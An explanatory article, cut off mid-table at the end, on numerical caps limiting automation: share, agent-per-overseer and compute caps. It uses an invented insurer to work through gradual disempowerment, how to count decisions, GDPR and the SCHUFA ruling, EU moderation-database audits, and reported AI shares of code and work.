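# Numerical limits on automation: shares of decisions, agents per person and overseer ratios

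## What a numerical limit on automation consists of

A numerical limit on automation, or cap, is a rule in a law or contract that sets a numerical maximum on how much work or decision-making people may hand to AI systems. The maximum may be a percentage of decisions, a number of AI agents per responsible employee, or an amount of computing power. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps without instruction at each step.

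Most AI rules concern a particular system or decision, such as whether a model is safe to release or whether a bank had grounds to refuse a loan. A cap instead limits the total amount of automation. Much of the worry about that total goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave the worry its usual name.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, who can stop paying, fighting or turning up if a government treats them badly enough. People therefore have some influence over large institutions that doesn't come from a constitution.

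AI that does the same work for less money removes the need for human workers. Each employer who switches to AI is acting sensibly, and employers who don't switch lose business to those who do. Institutions keep functioning, but they are under less pressure to look after people. Changes in one area also drive changes in others, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. All of this can happen without any AI system rebelling or malfunctioning, unlike the sudden takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, similarly says in its interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that each act of delegation may make sense, but millions of them can still leave no human really deciding anything.

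This argument is based on incentives, and losing influence may not make people worse off. Landed aristocrats lost much of their relative power as economies industrialized, but many stayed comfortable. People might likewise be better off with a shrinking share of a growing economy. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the aristocrats' property was safe as long as courts and police forces, which were made up of people, protected it.

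Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the drift, for instance by AI's share of gross domestic product, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Their remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, restrictions on AI's participation in markets, and taxes on AI revenue. They set no figures, but setting a maximum for one of their measures would create a cap. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) instead recommends minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions.

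Kulveit and colleagues are wary of relying on such limits and regard them as stopgaps. Limiting AI means giving up something of value, and the more valuable it is, the more a firm or state gains by getting around the limit. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline scenario even if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and knows of no good solution.

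### An invented insurer

The example below uses an invented insurer, with invented figures, to test what a cap would do. The insurer settles 100,000 claims a month, worth $100 million.

| Claims | Number per month | Average value | Total value | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95,000 | $400 | $38 million | AI |
| Large | 5,000 | $12,400 | $62 million | People |

The insurer runs 500 AI agents and employs 25 reviewers, or 20 agents per reviewer. The reviewers decide the large claims, 200 each per month. They are also the insurer's overseers, the people it assigns to watch, approve or correct what its AI systems do. There are 3,800 small claims per reviewer per month.

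AI decides 95 percent of this insurer's claims, and those claims account for 38 percent of the money involved. A 50 percent cap would put the company far over the limit if it applied to the number of claims, but well under if it applied to the amount of money.

### Safety, jobs and political power

People may want a cap for different reasons. Some want to prevent accidents. In November 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

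Other limits are meant to keep people in work. HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas* reports a forecast by the advisory firm Gartner that at least 30% of the leading economies will introduce "certified human quotas" by 2032. SBAM's *Will Human Quotas be the Next Frontier in Workforce Diversity?* (2025) describes these quotas, which so far exist only as a forecast, as a set percentage of human involvement in automated work.

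Political power is a third reason, and the one closest to the work of Kulveit and colleagues. Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Krell's amendment contains no percentage, but a cap could serve the same purpose.

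A limit that serves one of these purposes can fail to serve another. Suppose the law allows the insurer 20 agents per reviewer, its present ratio, and a software update then doubles the speed of each agent. The insurer would need only 250 agents and, under the cap, only 13 reviewers, provided they could also get through the large claims. Cutting to 13 would comply with the cap but eliminate almost half the reviewers' jobs, and each remaining reviewer would answer for about 7,300 small claims a month, up from 3,800. The rule would have failed to protect jobs and would probably have failed as a safety measure too.

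Even a cap that saved the jobs would not necessarily preserve the influence that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. If the insurer could run just as well without its reviewers and keeps them only because the law requires it, their threat to walk out has force only while the law does. They then depend on the vote for protection, rather than on the insurer's need for their work. An economy-wide cap has the opposite weakness, because it might leave people with half of all economic activity and still permit full automation of the electricity grid, where a safety regulator would least want it.

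A numerical limit is a proxy for its purpose, and firms will focus on meeting the number. The LessWrong essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* cites Goodhart's law on this point, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The essay still describes standard measures of human empowerment as useful, provided they are good ones.

### The parts of a cap

No one could follow or enforce a limit of "no more than 50 percent AI" until its drafters had settled several other questions.

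- The unit of delegation is the thing the cap counts. For the insurer it could be a claim, a payment, an agent or a token. A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes in one step.
- The numerator and the denominator say what the rule divides by what. If AI recommends a payment and a reviewer approves it after ten seconds, the drafter must decide whether that claim belongs with the AI decisions. Where the denominator is people, the drafter must say whether trainees, part-timers and contractors count.
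- Weights decide whether every unit counts the same. A stakes weight is a number that makes a consequential decision count for more than a trivial one. Weighting claims by their dollar value is a simple version.
- Scope may be a firm, a sector or a country. A cap on each insurer rules out a fully automated one. The same cap on the insurance sector as a whole permits it, if the other insurers automate less.
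- The period matters because work comes in bursts. A hailstorm that brings 50,000 small claims in a week could push the insurer over a weekly cap and barely move its annual average.
- Someone has to be able to check. The insurer holds all the records, and it has a reason to classify borderline claims in its own favor.

A bill now before the California legislature would cap the share of computing power that leading AI companies devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. The numerator is the computing power a company uses for AI systems that build more capable successors, and the denominator is presumably all the computing power it uses.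 The cap would apply to the five labs moving fastest, which Becker has not named. Companies would report monthly, independent evaluators would verify the reports, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap every quarter.

Press accounts of the bill give no percentage. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the emergency office could set the limits, but only after making regulatory findings and reviewing less burdensome options. The office could also require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk, whereas the bill's other limits are maximums. Leaving the figure to an agency makes sense when the technology changes every few months, but it postpones the hardest argument. The numerator will also be difficult to measure, because a coding agent that speeds up all of a lab's engineering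 also speeds up work on the next model, and the lab's accountants would have to work out how much of the agent's use to attribute to that model.

Two federal proposals are relevant to checking compliance with a numerical limit, though neither sets one. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work that AI completes without human review. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A regulator would need some kind of registry to count agents, but one that listed only trusted agents would leave out the others.

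A cap also differs from a threshold, which triggers obligations for those who exceed it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a federal bill that uses an amount of computing power to identify the most powerful models. Their developers would have to take part in a federal evaluation program and hand over code, training data and other material on request. Developers that complied could exceed the threshold by any amount, whereas a cap would prohibit them from exceeding it at all.

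### Share caps, agent caps and compute caps

Proposals for limiting automation by number fall into three families, according to what they count.

A share cap limits the fraction of decisions, or of economic activity, that AI handles. If the cap is a fraction *s*, then AI may make at most *s*/(1 − *s*) decisions for every decision a person makes. A 95 percent cap allows 19 AI decisions per human decision and a 98 percent cap allows 49, so raising the cap by three percentage points multiplies the permitted automation by more than two and a half.

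An agent cap limits the number of AI agents for which one person may be responsible. It is a type of overseer ratio, which is the number of machines, agents or cases per human supervisor. Robotaxi companies use such ratios, counting vehicles per remote operator. An agent cap of 20 allows the insurer exactly the 500 agents it has now, and it would have to hire five more reviewers to add 100 agents. The cap does not limit how many claims each agent settles, as the software update showed. The unit is also somewhat vague. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* defines agents partly by their ability to carry out, on their own, "relatively long and complex" series of steps in pursuit of a goal, and an inspector would find it hard to judge what counts as "relatively long".

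A compute cap limits the computing power or the tokens used per overseer in a given period. It usually applies to inference compute, the computing operations used to run a trained model rather than to train it. The insurer might allow each reviewer a set number of tokens of agent activity a month. This would constrain an agent that worked twice as fast if it used twice as many tokens to do so, but not one that settled more claims with the same number of tokens.

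Becker's bill does not fit neatly into any of these families. It limits a fraction, like a share cap, and counts computing power, like a compute cap, but the limit does not depend on how many people oversee the machines.

### Limits in existing law

As of December 2026, no law appears to cap AI's share of decisions in general. Legislators have instead reserved certain kinds of decisions for people, regardless of how many there are.

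Italy comes nearest to a share cap. Article 13 of its Law 132/2025, which took effect on October 10, 2025, allows professionals such as lawyers to use AI only for support activities and requires human intellectual work to prevail ("con prevalenza del lavoro", as printed in Finanza e Fisco). *Trust at the core*, published by MediaLaws, explains that prevalence here has a qualitative meaning, namely human critical judgment and the final power to decide. A numerical reading would require more than half of the work to be human. Under the qualitative reading, a lawyer could let AI draft most of the pages in a contract and comply by judging and correcting the draft. The paper suggests keeping annotated drafts and verified sources as proof of the human contribution. It found no equivalent rule in Spain, France, Germany, Finland or Ireland.

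Other parts of the same Italian law limit automation by type of decision. Public administrations may use AI to speed up procedures, but humans remain responsible for decisions, according to Orrick's *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025). In the courts, judges, not AI, interpret the law, assess the facts and adopt judicial measures, according to Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law*.

European data protection law is older and reaches further. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* summarizes it as giving people a qualified right not to face decisions made by a machine alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. California's Senate Bill 947, a 2026 proposal, has the same structure. According to PYMNTS, it would forbid companies to fire or discipline a worker solely on the basis of an automated system's output, and would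 require a human review with supporting evidence.

Under rules like these, the insurer's 95 percent does not determine whether it is acting lawfully. A court would examine a single claim to decide whether the refusal significantly affected the customer and whether a person had any real part in it. The insurer could automate every small claim if $400 is too little to be significant, but even one wholly automated refusal may be unlawful if it is enough.

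LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes Britain's version of the European rule except where a decision involves special category data, such as health records. Otherwise, public bodies may fully automate important public interest tasks, but they must still clearly explain to people the logic and consequences of a decision. LOTI expects that this requirement may limit widespread use.

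## What counts as one decision

To enforce a cap on AI's share of decisions, a regulator has to count decisions, which are harder to count than vehicles or employees. Settling one insurance claim involves opening a file, checking the policy, judging the damage and approving a payment. That could count as one decision or four, and AI's share may depend on which count the regulator uses.

### One act under many descriptions

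Philosophers have disagreed about a version of this problem since the 1950s. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm up and down, and by doing so works a pump, fills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, traces the modern debate to her question of whether he performs four actions or one.

Anscombe answered that the man at the pump performs one action. In these circumstances, moving his arm is working the pump, which is replenishing the water supply, which is poisoning the household, so all four descriptions are of the same action. Donald Davidson agreed, giving the example of a person who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, but has done only one thing.

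Alvin Goldman counted four actions. On his account, an action is a person's having a property at a time, such as the property of pumping water. Two actions are the same only if the person, the property and the time are all the same. Pumping water and poisoning people are different properties, so they are different actions, although one "generates" the other. This link between actions can be causal or conventional. A driver who extends an arm from a car window signals a turn only because the rules of the road say that the gesture means this. Likewise, an insurance adjuster's click on "approve" commits the company to pay only because the company's rules make the click an approval.

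The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out awkward results for both views. Goldman seems committed to saying that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has done three separate pumpings. For Anscombe and Davidson, the man's moving his arm and the poisoning are the same action, so if the first causes the second, the action causes itself. Their view also has trouble with time. Pfeifer, who defends the one-action view, gives the example of a man who shoots someone at noon, where the victim dies at midnight. If the shooting is the killing, the man finished killing the victim twelve hours before the victim died.

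The dispute has practical consequences. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a New Jersey woman who shot her boyfriend. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley wondered how the two possession offenses could each deserve punishment if they were not distinct actions.

Courts can count offenses without a theory of what makes something one action, because statutes define the offenses and prosecutors count under those definitions. The drafters of a cap could likewise define a decision, for example as "a payment or refusal of a claim". That would make the count definite, but the result would depend largely on the definition they chose.

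### Claims, steps and policies

Suppose the invented insurer handles each claim in ten steps, from logging it to approving or refusing it. AI does all ten steps for the month's 95,000 small claims and the first nine for the 5,000 large ones. People do only the last step for the large claims, but they also wrote the settlement policy that AI and people both follow.

| What counts as a decision | Number in a month | Made by people | AI's share |
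|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
| Each step | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| The settlement policy | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The insurer would exceed a 50 percent cap under either of the first two counts but easily comply under the third, even though its treatment of customers would be the same under all three.

Another problem with counting steps is that their number depends on how engineers arrange the software. Suppose the insurer buys a better AI model that does its part of each claim in a single pass. There are now 105,000 steps a month, and AI takes 100,000 of them. AI's share has fallen from 99.5 to 95.2 percent, although people decide no more than before.

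Steps also differ in importance. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, argues that earlier steps limit what can be decided at the final one. If AI sorts the public's responses to a consultation into themes, officials still choose the policy, but a different sorting might have led them to a different choice. Automating a purely mechanical step, such as forwarding a report, takes none of the decision away from the official.

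That suggests counting only the steps that involve judgment. At the insurer, these might be identifying the cause of the damage, screening for fraud, estimating the repair cost and giving final approval. AI's share would then be 98.75 percent. But a regulator would have to decide which steps in each firm's procedures were mechanical, and do so again whenever the firm changed them.

### Rules and cases

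The zero in the table depends on counting every case under a rule as a decision by whoever wrote the rule. Suppose the insurer's claims director signs a settlement policy, and software applies it to a million small claims. This could count as one decision by the director, a million by the director, or a million by the software.

There is a reasonable argument for crediting the director with all of them. Davidson held that if someone flips a switch and this alerts a prowler, that person has alerted the prowler. Philosophers call this the accordion effect, because the description of an act can stretch to include its consequences. By the same reasoning, a director whose signature leads to a refusal has refused the claim. The director could also change thousands of outcomes by amending one line of the policy, which no individual reviewer could do.

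But Anscombe and Davidson also held that an act is intentional only under some descriptions. The person at the switch meant to turn on the light, not to alert anyone. The director meant to adopt a policy, but has never heard of most of the customers it affects. The timing problem applies here too, because if signing the policy in January is the same act as refusing a claim in June, the director refused the claim months before the customer's roof leaked.

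It may be more useful to ask how much the policy leaves open. "Pay any windshield claim under $1,000 if there is a photo and the premiums are up to date" leaves the software very little to decide, and the director could predict nearly every outcome, while "Settle small claims fairly" leaves almost everything to the software. A regulator could test this by giving the policy and a sample of case files to several people who had not seen the AI's answers. If they nearly always reached the same outcomes as the software, the policy had settled the cases, but if they often disagreed with one another, the AI had made the choice.

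Policies are a poor unit for a cap on AI's share of decisions. With a single policy, the share can only be 0 or 100 percent, and which it is could depend on whether the director wrote the policy or merely signed an AI's draft. A firm could also raise its count of human decisions by splitting one policy into a hundred memos.

Counting cases avoids those problems and reflects that each customer gets a separate answer. But it obscures the danger that a million decisions under one rule can all go wrong together. A reviewer who misreads a hail claim harms one customer, whereas a mistake in the policy or the AI model may harm everyone with a similar claim.

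Asking who is responsible does not help either. The insurer is responsible for its refusals whether a reviewer, a director or software produced them. As benjosaur points out, a requirement that people make the decisions has to involve more than accountability, or an official could satisfy it by agreeing to take the blame.

### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in Europe the right not to face significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The regulation's preamble gives the example of an automatic refusal of an online credit application. People at the bank will normally have approved the lending criteria, so having people write the rule evidently does not make the refusal a human decision. The insurer could not use its human-written policy to argue that it had automated nothing.

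Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so one genuine human step out of ten may be enough to take a claim outside it, even if AI did the other nine. Firms may also make fully automated decisions where a contract requires them, where legislation authorizes them or where the person explicitly consents. If a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

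In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to determine which of several steps was the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

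The CJEU rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. When a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, the score is itself an automated decision. This was the contested part of the case. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 could cover a refusal of credit.

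The judges were trying to close a loophole. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, because it would not have made a decision. The lender generally couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This makes sense as protection for borrowers, but it complicates counting. The same calculation is a decision if lenders nearly always follow it, and presumably isn't if they treat it as one factor among many. An auditor would need a percentage in place of "almost all", and SCHUFA can't count its decisions without knowing what its customers do with the scores. The judges did not settle whether the lender's refusal was also an automated decision. If it was, one loan application produced two decisions, recorded by two companies.

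The ruling could also affect how the insurer's large claims are counted. If the ninth step is an AI recommendation that reviewers nearly always approve, the recommendation may be the real decision, and AI's share by claim would then be 100 percent rather than 95. The CJEU case involved separate companies, and the court's reasoning may not extend to two steps inside one firm. The ruling would still give a regulator grounds to be suspicious of a firm that put a person at the end of an automated process just to stay under a cap.

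Another EU law, the AI Act, allows for AI contributing to a decision without making it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions. An explanation can describe how a person and an AI system both contributed to a decision, but applying a share cap requires expressing that mix as a number.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

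The largest running count that separates human from automated decisions covers content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services that remove or restrict a user's content must send that user a "statement of reasons". Online platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The statement sets out the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground and any use of automation. *Record Sufficiency* calls it the most developed record of individual decisions with prescribed content.

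In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms had marked 43 percent of these decisions as fully automated. The six-month total on the Commission's search page was 3.07 billion around July 20, so the denominator grew by almost a quarter in about six weeks.

A few large marketplaces dominate the total behind the 43 percent figure, so quoting it as AI's share of content moderation in Europe would be misleading. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent compilation of the data, Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of statements a month about product listings. A change in how one company handles its catalog could move the figure for the whole database, even if no social network changed its moderation.

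The database also leaves out decisions to do nothing. Leaving a post up after software scans it is a decision too, but the platform files a statement only if it restricts something. Suppose the insurer likewise counted only refusals, and AI refused 2 percent of small claims while reviewers refused 20 percent of large ones. That would make 1,900 refusals by AI and 1,000 by people, so AI's share would be about 66 percent instead of 95.

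It is also unclear how much one statement should cover. The sample statement in the European Commission's *API and Schema* combines four restrictions: the platform disables some content, ends payments to the user, suspends the service and suspends the account. These might well call for one statement on Anscombe's and Davidson's views, and four on Goldman's. Each statement has one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

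### What the audits found

In July 2025 the Commission introduced common templates for platforms' periodic moderation reports and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the reports of eight large social media platforms for the same months. The table gives the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, which should be about the same in both sources.

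| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
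| X | None | 20.87 million |

In its reports, YouTube counted about 176 times as many actions on users' content as it filed in the database, but its two counts for advertisements were almost identical. For actions that began with a notice of illegal content, Snapchat filed 1.76 million in the database but counted 2,961 in its reports.

The platforms also disagreed about what automation means. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta, which owns both, described extensive automated moderation in its reports. X classed nearly all its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared.

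Pinterest described 99 percent of its decisions as partially automated, but its reports gave very high levels of full automation. If it relabeled those decisions, about 167 million statements, as fully automated, the fully automated share for all eight platforms would rise by about 27 percentage points, even though no platform had changed how it moderates.

Pinterest's volume is also peculiar. It filed about two statements per EU user, up from roughly half a statement when the database was new, and the typical item was about a year old. These figures would make sense if a reviewer judged an image once and software then removed every copy, including old ones. "Partially automated" would then be a fair label for many removals that followed from one human judgment. Trujillo and colleagues call the increase odd but do not offer this explanation.

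*The DSA Transparency Database*, an earlier audit by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), covered 353 million records from the first 100 days and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. The common templates have evidently not solved the problem. The 2026 audit recommends clearer definitions of full, partial and no automation, and suggests that platforms may use partly separate systems for the database and the reports.

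Confusion may therefore explain much of the mismatch. These platforms face no limit on how much they automate, but a cap would give them a strong reason to classify every ambiguous case as "partially automated".

### Units a regulator could use

A good unit must be countable by outsiders and bear on whether people are in control. It is hard to find one that does well on both.

Acts with legal effect are fairly easy to count. When the insurer pays a claim, refuses one or cancels a policy, it keeps a record in case it has to defend itself in court. Counting only these acts excludes drafts and internal steps, but it also excludes some important acts. A low credit score doesn't by itself change anyone's legal rights, and neither does a platform's choice to show a post to fewer people. Article 22 covers "similarly significant" effects for this reason, which makes the boundary vaguer. A count of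 legal acts also includes many trivial ones. Every online sale is a contract, so a shop with automated checkouts would have an automated share close to 100 percent even if people made all its important choices.

Irreversible commitments are more closely related to control, since people who can undo what an AI system did have kept some power over it. But it is hard to define what is irreversible. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them. These decisions were formally reversible, but restoring a campaign post after election day doesn't help the candidate. The insurer could try to recover a mistaken $400 payment, but might spend more than $400 doing it. Still, a cap on irreversible acts would encourage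 firms to add waiting periods and effective appeals to stay within it, and customers would benefit from both.

Changes visible outside the firm are the easiest to check, because someone else has a record of them, such as a customer with a refusal letter or a bank that handled a payment. A regulator could survey a sample of customers and compare their answers with the insurer's totals. Rearranging the software would not change the count, since 100,000 claims would still produce 100,000 answers. But this unit would be useless for AI development inside a lab, because the self-improvement that Becker's California bill would limit could advance considerably before anyone outside noticed a change.

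For a business like the insurer, it is probably best to define a decision as an outcome that reaches a particular person outside the firm, and to count it once for each person affected. The insurer would also have to record what the AI recommended and whether the reviewer changed it, or nobody could tell which approvals were real decisions. The EU database has no dedicated field for this information.

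Even with this unit, a cap would need separate totals for different kinds of decision, so that claims are compared only with other claims. Suppose the claims director personally approves a change in premiums for two million customers. If the insurer counts each customer's letter as a human decision, AI's share for that month falls from 95 percent to 4.5 percent, even though AI still settles all 95,000 small claims.

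## AI's share of decisions and of the economy

Once a regulator has chosen a unit, AI's share can rise because people hand over work or because AI does extra work that nobody did before. Suppose a firm's programmers write 100 pages of code a week and AI writes another 100, so AI's share is 50 percent. If AI triples its output and the programmers still write 100 pages, AI's share rises to 75 percent.

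Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers may have written as much code as before while total output doubled, or half as much while total output stayed level, and a cap on AI's share would treat both cases the same.

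Total output may well have grown. At the AI company Anthropic, code submissions per engineer rose fivefold within six months, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's study of its own workforce.

### Shares reported in 2025 and 2026

Google's 75 percent covers only Google's new code, and engineers had to approve what AI wrote. The software company Sonar got a much lower figure, 42 percent, from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals. According to EconoTimes, they estimated how much of the code they committed or contributed in 2025 AI had "generated or significantly assisted". Sonar's figure, unlike Google's, includes code that people wrote with significant help from AI. Neither figure measures AI's share of code across the software industry.

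Press coverage can also omit a figure's denominator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90 percent of the company's code, then moments later limited this to some of its teams. Most of the coverage left out the limit, according to the website The State of AI. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Sundar Pichai considered the share of AI-written code no longer relevant at Google, which was tracking productivity and quality instead.

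Another possible unit is working time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, or about 86 percent of the total. According to 华尔街见闻, this count excludes fully autonomous agents, so AI's full share would be higher. But an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's work, and one engineer can run several agents at once. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Because employees can't correct what they have no time to read, this finding may be more useful for a cap meant to keep people in control.

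The longest series of figures comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a set of reports on how people use the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into "automated" ones, where Claude completes a task with little input from the user, and "augmented" ones, where the user learns, gets feedback or works on the task with Claude. The table shows Anthropic's (2026) results for its chat service, Claude.ai. The first two August figures are calculated from the reported changes between August and November.

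| Month | Augmented | Automated | Directive (a type of automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The two types of automated conversation are directive conversations and feedback loops. In a directive conversation, the user hands over the task with minimal back-and-forth. In June 2026, Anthropic gave an example of a feedback loop in which a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Many people would say this user was still in charge of the email.

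The denominator is conversations on one company's website, many of them unrelated to work. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that 42 percent of conversations in February were personal and 12 percent were coursework. The denominator also excludes work that people did without Claude.

The series also depends on how engineers design the software. Businesses usually build Claude into their own programs through an application programming interface (API). In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business uses through the API were automated, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai. By February 2026, the automated share of API use had fallen sharply. The trade publication PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in classification. A plausible mechanism is that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks.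 The insurer's count of steps also depends on how the software divides the work.

AI's share of financial trading is harder still to measure. Anthropic found that automated trading and market operations at least doubled as a share of Claude's API use in three months. This doesn't measure AI's share of trades, and some of the work is proposing investments or informing human traders. The share of trades would also depend on what is counted. If a fund manager decides to buy a million shares and software splits the purchase into 5,000 orders, AI's share is close to 100 percent of orders and zero percent of investment decisions.

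### How AI's share of spending can fall as it does more

Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP). GDP values goods and services at market prices, which is a problem when automation makes them cheaper.

Suppose that two sectors each sell 100 units at $1. One of them automates, its price falls to one cent, and its sales double.

| Sector | Units sold | Price | Value of sales | Share of value |
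|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before automation | 100 each | $1.00 | $100 each | 50% each |
| Automated sector, after | 200 | $0.01 | $2 | 2% |
| Other sector, after | 100 | $1.00 | $100 | 98% |

Suppose an automated sector and a human sector each sell 100 units at the same price, so each accounts for half of the economy by value. If the automated sector's price then falls by 99 percent and its sales double, it produces two thirds of all units but accounts for about 2 percent of their value. It would have to sell 10,000 units, a hundred times its original number, to keep its half. A law that limited automated production to 50 percent of the economy by value would therefore become looser as the machines improved.

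The economist William Baumol described the other side of this effect in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Musicians will find other jobs if their pay doesn't keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Spending tends to shift toward the work that is hardest to speed up.

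Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model the economy needs many different tasks. Machines do a fraction β of them and people do the rest. If *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* the amount of labor, then

income of machines ÷ income of workers = (β / (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (*K* / *L*)^ρ.

The number ρ describes how easily one task can replace another, and it is negative when tasks are poor substitutes. If ρ = −1, for example, the ratio of machines' income to workers' income is (β / (1 − β))² divided by *K*/*L*, where β is the share of tasks done by machines and *K*/*L* is the amount of machinery per worker. When machines do half the tasks and *K* equals *L*, machines and workers each earn half of all income. If the machines' share of the tasks then rises to three quarters, the first term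 rises from 1 to 9, and with the same amount of machinery their share of income rises to 90 percent. But people tend to build more machines when they are cheap. With nine times as much machinery per worker, the machines' share of income returns to 50 percent, and with eighteen times as much it falls to a third, even though machines now do three quarters of the tasks instead of half.

This result favors workers only while some essential tasks still need people. If machines can do everything, β is 1 and workers' share of income is zero. If tasks can easily replace one another, ρ is positive, and more machinery raises the machines' share.

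The price effect can also appear inside a firm. Suppose the invented insurer pays $10,000 a month for its 500 agents and $150,000 for its 25 reviewers. AI decides 95 percent of the claims but accounts for only about 6 percent of the cost of handling them. If the AI supplier halves its prices, AI's share of the cost drops to about 3 percent, with no change for customers.

A regulator could partly correct for this by using prices from before automation. At $1 a unit, the automated sector in the table would account for 67 percent of total value instead of 2 percent. Statisticians do something similar when they adjust GDP for inflation. However, services that AI made possible have no earlier price, and each year old prices become a worse guide to what people value.

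### Votes and voting power

Even a carefully measured share can mislead about who gets the outcomes they want. This is clearest in voting, because voting rules set exactly how much support a proposal needs.

If three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes in a company, and a motion needs 51 percent to pass, any two of them can pass it but none can alone. C therefore has as much voting power as A or B, despite holding far fewer votes.

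The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf popularized in 1965, quantifies this observation. It counts the winning groups in which each voter is critical, meaning that the group would lose without that voter.

| Winning group | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
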